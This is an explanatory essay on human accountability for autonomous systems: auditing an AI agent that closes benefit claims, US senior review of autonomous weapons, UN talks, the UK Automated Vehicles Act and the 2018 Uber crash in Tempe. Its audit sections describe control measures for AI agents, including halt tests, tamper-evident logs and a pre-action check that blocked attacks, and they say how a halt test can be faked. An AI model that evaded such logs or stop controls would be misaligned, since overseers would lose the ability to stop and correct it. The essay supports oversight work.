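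In its Playbook, NIST suggests asking whether the person who investigates concerns about an AI has authority to "modify, limit, or stop" its use. An auditor can go further and ask that person to stop the AI. This is safest on a copy of the system that uses made-up claims but has the same controls and staff. The auditor chooses an awkward hour, gives no warning, and measures the time from the order to the agent's last action. The evidence is a record showing that all activity stopped, including the sending of letters already in the queue. A company can fake a good result by having an engineer stand by, or by providing a button that closes the agent's window while its tasks continue in the background.

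The auditor asks the deputy director to stop the agent at six o'clock on a Friday evening. She has the authority to stop it but no switch to do it with, and the integrator's helpline is closed until nine on Monday. Once deployed, the agent would handle 630 claims and close about 105 in those 63 hours.

A rehearsal tests what happens before and after someone gives the order to stop. In this one, the auditor alters the test copy so that the agent misreads dates and closes the claims of ten people who had replied on time. The auditor then waits to see who notices, who reopens the claims, who tells the claimants and who can work out the cause. Observers should write down the times and decisions, because a discussion of what everyone would do is much weaker evidence. A rehearsal is also much weaker evidence if the staff have seen the script.

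After two days nobody at the agency has noticed. The auditor sends a letter of complaint from one of the invented claimants, but the agent handles the incoming post and files the letter as a late document. When the auditor reveals the fault, the integrator's engineers find that their log records the time of each closure, but not which letter the agent had read or which model version it was using. They cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model, the scanning software or the integrator's own instructions.

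### Records that must exist from the first day

This last failure is hard to repair later, because investigators cannot recover details that the system never recorded. Flight recorders solve much of this problem in aviation, and Falco and colleagues want an equivalent for other automated systems. They say investigators also need witnesses, physical evidence, and people to interpret it all.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents. To judge an agent's action afterwards, an investigator must establish what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it complied with the rules, and who or what was responsible, and must be able to trust the record. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on information that none of the relevant log entries contain, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent kept the rule. For example, suppose the agency requires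 a caseworker's approval before any claim is closed. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent broke the rule, however many entries it contains.

For the benefits agent, the log would need to hold at least the following from the first claim:

- each action, with the full instruction, the data that came back and the time
- blocked or failed attempts, and any retries
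- the rule that applied and the result of checking it
- each human approval, with the person's name and what was on the screen
- the version of the model and of each tool, and the person or program that started the task

Nian and colleagues grade protection against tampering on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry is linked to the one before by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so a change to one entry breaks the chain. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which outsiders can verify without relying on the original system. Even at level 3, a log can be false if the program wrote something untrue, so the auditor should compare a few entries with the letters and case files.

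The paper reports measurements from three tools. One scanned six well-known open-source agent projects, found 617 security weaknesses and classed 269 of them as critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, a tool within the project accepted unchecked input from the language model. These findings are only indirect evidence about records, since a program can be insecure and still keep a good log. Nian and colleagues reason that a project without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

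Their second tool checks each action before the agent carries it out, and writes a signed record of it. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless actions. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, far less than the one to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. Reviewing false alarms may take more time. If the benefits agent took ten actions per claim, the checks would delay it by about 20 seconds a day in total, but at the same error rate they would also raise about 29 false alarms a day for staff to review.

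The third tool is for cases where the logs are missing. It hides a statistical pattern in each agent's writing so that an investigator can later tell which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all information about the agents' identities, the alternatives scored at most 4 per cent for identifying agents. This tool scored 22 to 24 per cent, which is still too low to settle a dispute about blame. The pattern has to be added as the agent writes, so this method also needs preparation before deployment.

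These results suggest that good records don't take too many resources to keep, but Nian and colleagues developed all three tools themselves and have not yet fully audited a working system. For a responsibility audit, the main weakness is that the second tool records which agent acted but only part of the chain of people and programs behind it. The log might show that the agent closed a claim, but not who had allowed it to close claims. An agency could partly fill this gap by manually tagging each type of action with the name listed for it in the auditor's map. It would also have to decide how long to keep the log, which would contain many of the claimants' private details.

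### Reporting the gaps and deciding on release

The auditor's report should list each action for which nobody adequate is responsible, along with the evidence, the repair and the person who must make it. For the benefits agency, the main findings would look like this:

| On the chart | What the auditor found | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Head of safety, model developer | The model can change without the agency knowing | The contract fixes the version, and the agency must accept any new one |
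| Project manager, integrator | Only the integrator can stop the agent, and only in office hours; the log lacks essential details | The agency can cut off the agent's access itself, and a duty officer is always available to do so; the integrator extends the log |
| Deputy director | She thought caseworkers decided on closures | She answers for the closing rule and receives weekly figures on closures |
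| Senior caseworker | She did not know her role, never saw the closures and could not see the documents | Her team approves each closure, with the originals on screen and the power to overrule the agent |
| Nobody | The agent receives complaints about itself | A complaints officer receives them directly |

The repaired chart adds only two roles to the original four, a duty officer and a complaints officer, but each person now has the means to do their job. To confirm this, the auditor repeats the failed tests. On a Sunday night, the duty officer stops the test copy, including its outgoing letters, in four minutes.

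People can also weaken a report while writing it. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn that audits may become reputation management. Outside auditors also have reasons to please a client, which depend on who pays and licenses them. A company may advertise that its product has passed an audit without saying what the auditor examined. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) point out that such claims are hard to verify because audits remain poorly defined. Mökander and colleagues note that companies do not usually publish full governance reports, but recommend publishing at least a summary of application audits. A useful summary would give the audit's scope, tests and failures, as well as its conclusion.

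The auditor does not normally make the final decision. Under Mökander and colleagues' scheme, auditors may recommend changes to a company's governance, but the company remains responsible for acting on them. Raji and colleagues use fictional clients to illustrate two outcomes. A photo booth that detects smiles can go ahead once the company makes changes such as training it on more varied faces and asking users for permission. A tool that screens families for child abuse may have to be delayed or cancelled, because mistakes could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

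Raji and colleagues observe that engineers will want a threshold for acceptable performance, and that ethics has no settled ones. For responsibility, a simple minimum would be that no action goes live unless a particular person can stop it in time to prevent serious harm. This rule applies to each action separately, so an agency can release some functions and hold back others. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to check a closure, checking 40 closures a day will take six hours and 40 minutes, roughly another full-time job. The agency might release the sorting function at once and leave automatic closing switched off until it has hired someone to do the checks.

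A signed decision with reasons is good evidence that somebody took responsibility for the release. But a manager can make approval meaningless by attaching conditions that nobody later checks, or by calling the release a "pilot" when real claimants depend on it. To make sure the conditions are checked, the agency can have its technical staff keep each function locked until the auditor confirms that its conditions are met.

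### Changes that reopen the audit

An audit describes a system and its staff at a single point in time. Mökander and colleagues conclude that audits of language models must include some continuous checking after release, and Falco and colleagues expect every change to require fresh tests. Repeating all eight steps after every small correction would be too expensive, so the agency needs to agree in advance which changes reopen the audit and which steps the auditor must repeat.

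A new model version is the most obvious case. It may make different mistakes, which people who learned to spot the old ones may miss. The auditor should repeat the rehearsal with the senior caseworker, using a new set of claims with planted errors. The map probably needs revision only if the agent can now do something new.

The map needs revision if the agent gains new tools, because each tool may allow actions that nobody has agreed to answer for. If the integrator let the agent change claimants' bank details, for example, the agency would need to decide who approves the changes, who can reverse a payment to the wrong account, and whether the duty officer's switch also stops payments in progress. Some agents choose their own add-on tools as they work. The agency would have to limit such an agent to an approved list, or the audit would be out of date as soon as the agent picked a tool the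 audit had not covered.

Wider use is easier to overlook because the software may not change. If the agency doubled the number of claims, checking each day's closures would take the team more than 13 hours instead of under seven, and unless the agency hired more staff, the team would approve some closures without properly checking them. If the agency extended the agent from housing benefit to disability benefit, the caseworkers might not know the rules, and a wrong closure could do more harm. The agency can decide in advance what will reopen the audit, such as more than 50 closures in a day or a proposal to use the agent for another benefit.

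When a named person leaves, the line of responsibility breaks even if the system stays the same. NIST recommends that an organisation's inventory of AI systems include contact information for the people involved, but an up-to-date name does not show that the successor can do the job. The agency could include the handover in its normal procedure for departing staff. A deputy who has already passed the halt test would take over on the day of departure, and the successor would take charge only after an interview and a halt test. If no deputy has passed, the agency should switch off automatic closing until someone does.

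## Senior review of autonomous weapons

Since 2012 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has required senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons. These weapons may go no further until the officials give each required approval. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, most recently published as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen. US policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", although many people believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this was true even before the 2023 revision. The 2023 text sets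 the looser standard that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

### The two approvals

A weapon covered by the rules needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding (delivery to troops). The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve it both times. The third approval comes from the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and from the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

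These officials can judge only a design and test plans before development, but they should have test results before fielding. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and that it completes an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request operator input. Operators must be able to see what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off, and relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology. Lawyers also review whether the weapon is legal.

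The directive gives no figure for "sufficient confidence". It lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among the priorities for future research, which suggests that reviewers in 2023 had none to apply. According to the Arms Control Association, the revision's new ethical principles made the requirements stricter in one sense, but its clearer rules and a working group to organise the reviews also showed weapons programmes how to pass them. A clear procedure is useful to a monitor either way, because it shows which documents should exist.

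An approval covers a weapon only as the officials reviewed it. If its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again. A drone approved to attack radar stations in a desert would probably need new approvals before the army could use it against vehicles in a town.

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

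- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against objects such as incoming missiles in fast or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

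The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions or cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems.

A ship's gun that shoots down missiles under a sailor's supervision is therefore exempt, but the navy would need senior approval to let the gun select people as targets. The directive requires the department's acquisition guidance to make officials document any claim to one of the four exemptions, before development and again before fielding. A monitor should ask for those documents first, because a weapon wrongly classified as exempt never reaches the senior reviewers.

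Senior officials, ultimately the Deputy Secretary of Defense, can also waive the reviews in cases such as "urgent military need". The 2023 text kept this waiver from the 2012 version, and Human Rights Watch (2023) considers it a significant loophole.

### How often officials have used it

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo senior review. The Congressional Research Service found the same year that no weapon was known to have gone through it. Human Rights Watch cites both statements, which concern the 2012 version and don't cover what has happened since. The lack of known reviews has at least two possible explanations: the United States had built nothing that needed review, or officials had classified borderline weapons as exempt. An outsider would need the exemption documents to tell which.

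More weapons may soon need review. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the new doctrine envisages AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

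On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* reports that the memorandum gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new text.

The memorandum also affects who can stop a system. It requires agencies to ensure through contracts that no company can disable, block or materially modify the AI they rely on. Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic had wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use it in any way the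 Pentagon considered lawful. A commander has good reason not to want a supplier to switch off a weapon during a battle, but if the developer cannot stop the weapon, the military must have an officer who can do so at any hour.

Senior reviewers also depend on people lower down to notice when an approved weapon has changed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report for which GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's guidelines for responsible AI. The division that helps teach those guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. Ten projects are too few to represent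 all 300, and some were at an early stage, but the answers are a bad sign for any rule that relies on monitoring.

Another change, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, puts one director in charge of developing, buying and fielding many kinds of uncrewed and autonomous systems, including smaller drones and ground robots but excluding existing major programmes. One director is easier to find and question than a dozen programme managers. However, the director's job is to get these systems into service, and the director reports to the Deputy Secretary, who can waive senior review.

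The greatest weakness of the two approvals is that they do not establish who must answer for a particular harm. Suppose an approved weapon hits an ambulance. Three officials approved that type of weapon for fielding, a commander sent it out, and an operator supervised it. The directive calls for everyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to take appropriate care, and the department's ethical principles make its personnel responsible for their use of AI. These duties are so general that each person could blame somebody else's decision. The department could reduce this problem by requiring every request for fielding to include a responsibility map like the one in the benefits audit.

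### Legal review and the British officers

Most countries have a separate duty to check whether new weapons are lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Each state organises its own review and does not have to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own rules.

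A weapon may pass a legal review even if nobody has agreed to answer for it. Lawyers might well approve a drone that recognises tanks more reliably than a pilot does and operates only over empty desert, without asking who would explain a mistake. If a drone cannot distinguish soldiers from farmers, using it near a village would be unlawful even if an officer volunteered to take responsibility. Legal reviewers would have to look for a responsible person only if the law made having one a condition of using the weapon. Sparrow thinks the ethics of war sets that condition.

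Autonomy also makes the legal question harder. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are difficult to predict and limit, which threatens compliance with the rules protecting civilians. A tank-hunting drone that is lawful in the desert may not be lawful in a city, so the lawyers need evidence from realistic tests as well as a description of the design.

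Hegseth wants some of these reviews done quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo he signed on 28 September 2026 about weapons used against drones. Under the memo, lawyers should complete their review within ten days of receiving the information they need. That may be enough for a familiar kind of jammer, but it is very short for software that behaves differently from place to place. The memo also gives each approval hurdle a responsible owner and a deadline, and requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation. These are good tools for accountability, but here they mostly put pressure on people who delay or refuse.

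Britain comes closer to specifying who is responsible. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive published in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, including weapons. It requires the main defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees whether their AI follows the ministry's ethical principles. One principle is that human responsibility for AI-enabled systems must be clearly established, with defined means of human control throughout a system's life. This is close to what Wallach wanted a monitor to check. But an officer who oversees all the AI in the army, for example, can hardly understand every system or be available to stop each one, so they would need to know who below them can.

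### Accepting responsibility in advance

None of these procedures resolves what Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, calls hard cases, in which a weapon does harm although nobody acted intentionally or carelessly. In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed an answer that builds on the earlier idea from Champagne and his co-author that someone should volunteer to take responsibility.

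Taddeo and Blanchard call their answer a "moral gambit". The people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon accept moral responsibility for what they intend it to do and for effects they cannot predict, because they know such effects are possible and choose to go ahead anyway. This responsibility must belong to individuals, not just to an organisation, and must fall fairly on those who played a key part. The gambit is limited to non-lethal uses, so it cannot justify Sparrow's bomber.

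People who approve an autonomous weapon need safeguards so that they know what they are accepting. The weapon must be interpretable, with a reasonable assessment of how predictable it is, and the people deciding must know enough to understand it. Each decision to use it needs an analysis of risks and benefits and must meet a test of necessity. The military also needs a process for finding mistakes, assessing the damage and remedying it. Auditors should examine both the weapon and how the military buys and deploys it.

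A reply published in 2023 expresses doubt that military institutions would make senior review of autonomous weapons meaningful. Its main example is the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake, but its investigation found no violation of law. Two senior commanders recommended that nobody be punished, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, agreed. The reply also cites Amnesty International, which in 2014 criticised American military justice for relying on soldiers' own accounts and letting commanders decide which cases go to trial. If officers who accept responsibility would probably suffer no consequences, they risk little by accepting it, and doing so may encourage them to use these weapons too freely.

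The reply's second objection is that armies that do enforce accountability may become too cautious. It compares them with the US Food and Drug Administration, whose critics say that officials have reason to delay drugs because the public blames the agency for harm from drugs it approves but rarely for harm caused by delaying them. Officers who expected to be blamed for every accident might likewise refuse a non-lethal weapon that would have prevented worse harm.

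The Kabul strike is a single case and did not involve an autonomous weapon choosing its own target, but it exposes a weakness in the gambit. Investigators could find out who had taken part, so a form signed in advance would have added little, and the same commanders would still have decided what happened to those people. The gambit needs a forum outside the chain of command, such as an independent prosecutor or a legislative committee, with access to classified records. Taddeo and Blanchard's audits would give such a forum evidence, but auditors cannot replace it.

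Acceptance must also be voluntary. If a captain will lose a promotion by refusing, her signature shows only that she was under pressure, and after an accident that signature would make her an ideal moral crumple zone. Protecting her would mean letting officers refuse without penalty and asking for a signed explanation from those who approve a weapon as well as from those who reject it.

Even a genuine volunteer might not deserve punishment for something nobody could foresee. Like the driver with epilepsy, she knew there was a risk, but unlike the driver, she may have had no idea what kind of accident to expect. It seems fairer to require her to explain her decision and help put things right, and to punish her only if she was careless. That would also give her less reason to be overcautious. Overcaution is the less pressing worry for the United States at present, because Hegseth told commanders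 in his memo to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, and officers have little reason to be timid if nobody will hold them to account.

The oversight framework that Ilse Verdiesen and two colleagues published in 2021 has a place for the missing forum. It divides control of autonomous weapons into three layers: technical (the machine and its controls), socio-technical (its operators and their procedures) and governance (the institutions that oversee both). Each layer needs checks before, during and after deployment. Directive 3000.09 provides substantial checks in all three layers before deployment, through testing, training and senior review. The Kabul case suggests that governance after deployment is much weaker. The framework can help find such gaps, but it does not guarantee that a governance body is independent. The three officials who approve a weapon for fielding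 belong to the governance layer but also work for the department that wants the weapon.

### The UN talks

International rules could in principle require every country to have such oversight. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reports that on 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements for a future instrument but did not decide its legal form.

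The treaty's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November to early on 21 November, then gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument. They may recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* that governments would choose at the end between a binding text, a non-binding text and a mixture of the two.

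Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) describes how nearly 100 countries pressed for binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and the convention works by consensus. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

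The UN holds that states and the people involved in decisions to use these weapons remain responsible under international law, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Existing humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. Neither point settles which person must answer for a given strike. Before the conference, the UN human rights office raised concerns about accountability, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned that these weapons could erode it.

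A future instrument could narrow the question by requiring states to name, for each use, a commander who understands the weapon's limits and can stop it, and to keep the records an investigator would need. Someone would then have to check that states complied. The convention is not a promising precedent, because procedural disputes in November prevented the parties from reviewing how they carry out the rules they already have.

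## Authorisation of self-driving vehicles

British law allows a self-driving vehicle to be approved only if a party is answerable for it, whereas officials can approve an American autonomous weapon without settling who would answer for a particular strike. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which applies in England, Scotland and Wales, requires ministers to ensure that every authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. An authorisation takes effect only when the Secretary of State enters it in a public register, which must identify the entity. Much of the Act is not yet in force, but as written it comes close to the check that Wallach proposed.

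### The answerable company

The vehicle must first pass a self-driving test. It must be able to travel safely and legally under the control of its own equipment, with nobody monitoring it in order to step in. Ministers judge safety by a statement of principles, which Parliament must approve before they can authorise any vehicle. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorisation also specifies where and when a vehicle may drive itself, so a car might have permission for motorways but not for town centres. The official *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) explains that authorisation changes who is legally responsible for the vehicle's behaviour.

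The entity, normally a company, has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. Ministers must make regulations designed to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the entity has good repute and good financial standing and is competent. The Act therefore provides for checks on the entity's finances and competence as well as its identity, although the regulations will decide what standard is enough.

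The Act also avoids part of the difficulty that Matthias raised about machines that learn. An authorised vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence if a person were driving. The Act treats this imaginary driver's state of mind as impossible to prove, so the rule covers offences that need no proof of intent, such as running a red light. The regulator can then act against the entity without finding an engineer who foresaw the mistake, and the entity can have a duty to fix the problem even if nobody is to blame.

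### The driving seat and the empty car

Some self-driving vehicles will need a person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person commits no offence arising from the way it drives. They still count as the driver for other purposes, so the immunity does not cover being drunk or unlicensed. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, leaving the car parked illegally, or tampering with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

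The car may also issue a demand for the user to take over. Her immunity ends when the time allowed runs out, which could make her a moral crumple zone if the warning were too short or too quiet. Under the Act, ministers must require these cars to give a warning she can perceive, allow her enough time to prepare, and drive safely in the meantime. The car must also deal safely with a user who does not respond. If it fails to do so and an offence results, she keeps her immunity.

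Other vehicles will need nobody in charge, and the Act allows ministers to license operators for them, who must detect and respond to problems during the journey. If an empty taxi ran a red light, the regulator would normally turn to the self-driving entity, but if it broke down on a level crossing, the operator would have to notice and get help. One company could presumably be both the self-driving entity and the operator. It will be a crime to use a vehicle on the road with nobody able to control it unless it has both an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence will be two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

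### Information and sanctions

The regulator will be able to require entities and operators to provide information and produce staff for interview. The interview power covers anyone who does or has done paid work for the company, including people abroad. Rules may also require the company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it supplies, but only with that person's consent.

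A company commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds information it must provide, unless it took all reasonable precautions. The nominated individual is also guilty unless they took such precautions, and so is any senior manager who consented to the offence or connived in it. The maximum sentence is five years, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

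The nominated individual is named and has accepted the role, but may lack authority and capacity. The nominee answers for the information, not for the driving, and the Act does not require him or her to understand the software or be able to take cars off the road. A company could choose a junior compliance officer who signs whatever the engineers send. The defence of reasonable precautions would protect an officer who questioned the engineers, but it would be better for the regulator to check in advance that the officer could get answers from them.

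Most sanctions fall on the company. The regulator can order it to prevent a breach from recurring, to compensate road users, or to pay a penalty, which regulations may link to its turnover. The regulator can also suspend an authorisation while it investigates a suspected breach, and withdraw the authorisation if it confirms the breach. It can use these powers even if no one has been hurt.

### What is in force

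By late 2026 ministers had brought only part of the Act into force. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The trade site TaxiPoint reports that the government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, and a summary by Carrilho, updated in September 2026, also gives 2027.

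The permits allow companies to run commercial services with no human driver. The government's *Automated passenger services (APS) permitting scheme consultation* (2025) says they will cover pilots first and continue once the rest of the Act applies. Each permit specifies the area, the vehicles and the period, which is at most five years according to Digital Policy Alert. The holder must publish reports on how it protects passengers and meets the needs of older and disabled people. During the pilots, safety drivers need a taxi or private hire licence.

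If the service resembles a taxi service, every local licensing authority in the area must consent, according to *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), a guide for councils. Under the Act, an authority that does not reply within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, counts as having consented.

The transport minister Simon Lightwood promised independent assessment, monitoring and enforcement of safety when he presented the regulations to Parliament (Lightwood (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*). However, the permit scheme provisions that took effect in May did not include civil sanctions. Until those sanctions take effect, the main penalty for a company that breaks its permit conditions is probably losing the permit. The pilots therefore have a permit holder whom officials can question, but not yet an authorised self-driving entity with the duties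 described above.

### California and the federal government

California also requires a company to apply for a permit before it tests or deploys self-driving vehicles. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues manufacturers separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Applicants must show that they could pay $5 million in damages. The Public Utilities Commission separately authorises companies to carry passengers.

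When no driver is present, the department can hold the permit holder to account. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had not at first shown it footage of the dragging. Ordinary traffic offences were harder to enforce because police wrote tickets for drivers. A law passed in 2024, effective July 2026, lets officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead.

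The federal government has no equivalent check before deployment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicles and leaves the states to regulate how people use them. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and they need an exemption for a design that does not. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report about the 2023 accident and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Federal regulators can therefore pursue a company when a vehicle has no driver, but mostly after something has gone wrong.

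### The crash in Tempe

In December 2016, before its best-known accident, Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a state permit, arguing that California's rules did not apply to cars that a person was monitoring. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. Uber later got a permit and returned to California, but kept testing in Arizona too.

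On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, KPBS (2019) reported. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, published its findings the following year. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

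- 5.6 seconds before impact, the system detected Herzberg. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each change of category wiped out the record of her movement, and the software did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so it could not predict her path.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back for one second in such cases, in case of a false alarm.
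- 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to do so when braking could only soften a crash.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, the safety driver began to steer away. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The design relied on the safety driver to prevent such a crash. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands and foot hovering over the controls, and record unusual events on a tablet. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records contradicted this. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

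The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two sets of radar might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre re-created the crash on a closed course and also found that a standard car would avoid the pedestrian or slow considerably.

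Uber had removed another safeguard the previous autumn, when it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. In Tempe, Uber had 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors. It had cameras facing the drivers and had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. But supervisors seldom checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's.

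Uber's self-driving division had added the duties of safety manager to the job of its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. It had no safety department and no formal safety plan setting out who should assess which risks. An examiner who asked only for the name of the person responsible for safety would not have learned any of this.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. The other contributing factors it cited were the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

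Arizona had not required companies to apply before testing. Seventeen days before the crash, the governor signed an order requiring companies to submit a written statement of compliance, but only if they tested with nobody in the car. The department had no process for verifying these statements. Uber had a person in the car, so it submitted nothing. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, but by late 2019 the state still had no process for approving tests on safety grounds.

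Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. In March 2019 the county attorney handling the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by doing her job, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber's managers had chosen an arrangement that would fail if one person was distracted, and none of them faced trial.

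### What the British rules would have required

The British authorisation and permit requirements would not have stopped this test, even if all of the Act had been in force. A car travels "autonomously" under the Act only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. Vasquez was supposed to be monitoring the car in this way, so Uber would have needed neither an authorisation nor a self-driving entity. Uber tried to draw much the same distinction in San Francisco. A passenger permit would also have been irrelevant, because Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017.

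The Act would have made a great difference if Uber had wanted to run the same car with nobody monitoring it. Uber would have had to show that the car was as safe as a careful and competent driver, which seems impossible for software that could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing mid-block. The regulator could also have refused to accept Uber as the entity because its safety management was not competent. If Uber had withheld required information about the disabled brakes or the one-second delay, and someone had died as a result, the company and its nominated individual could have faced prosecution for the more serious offence.

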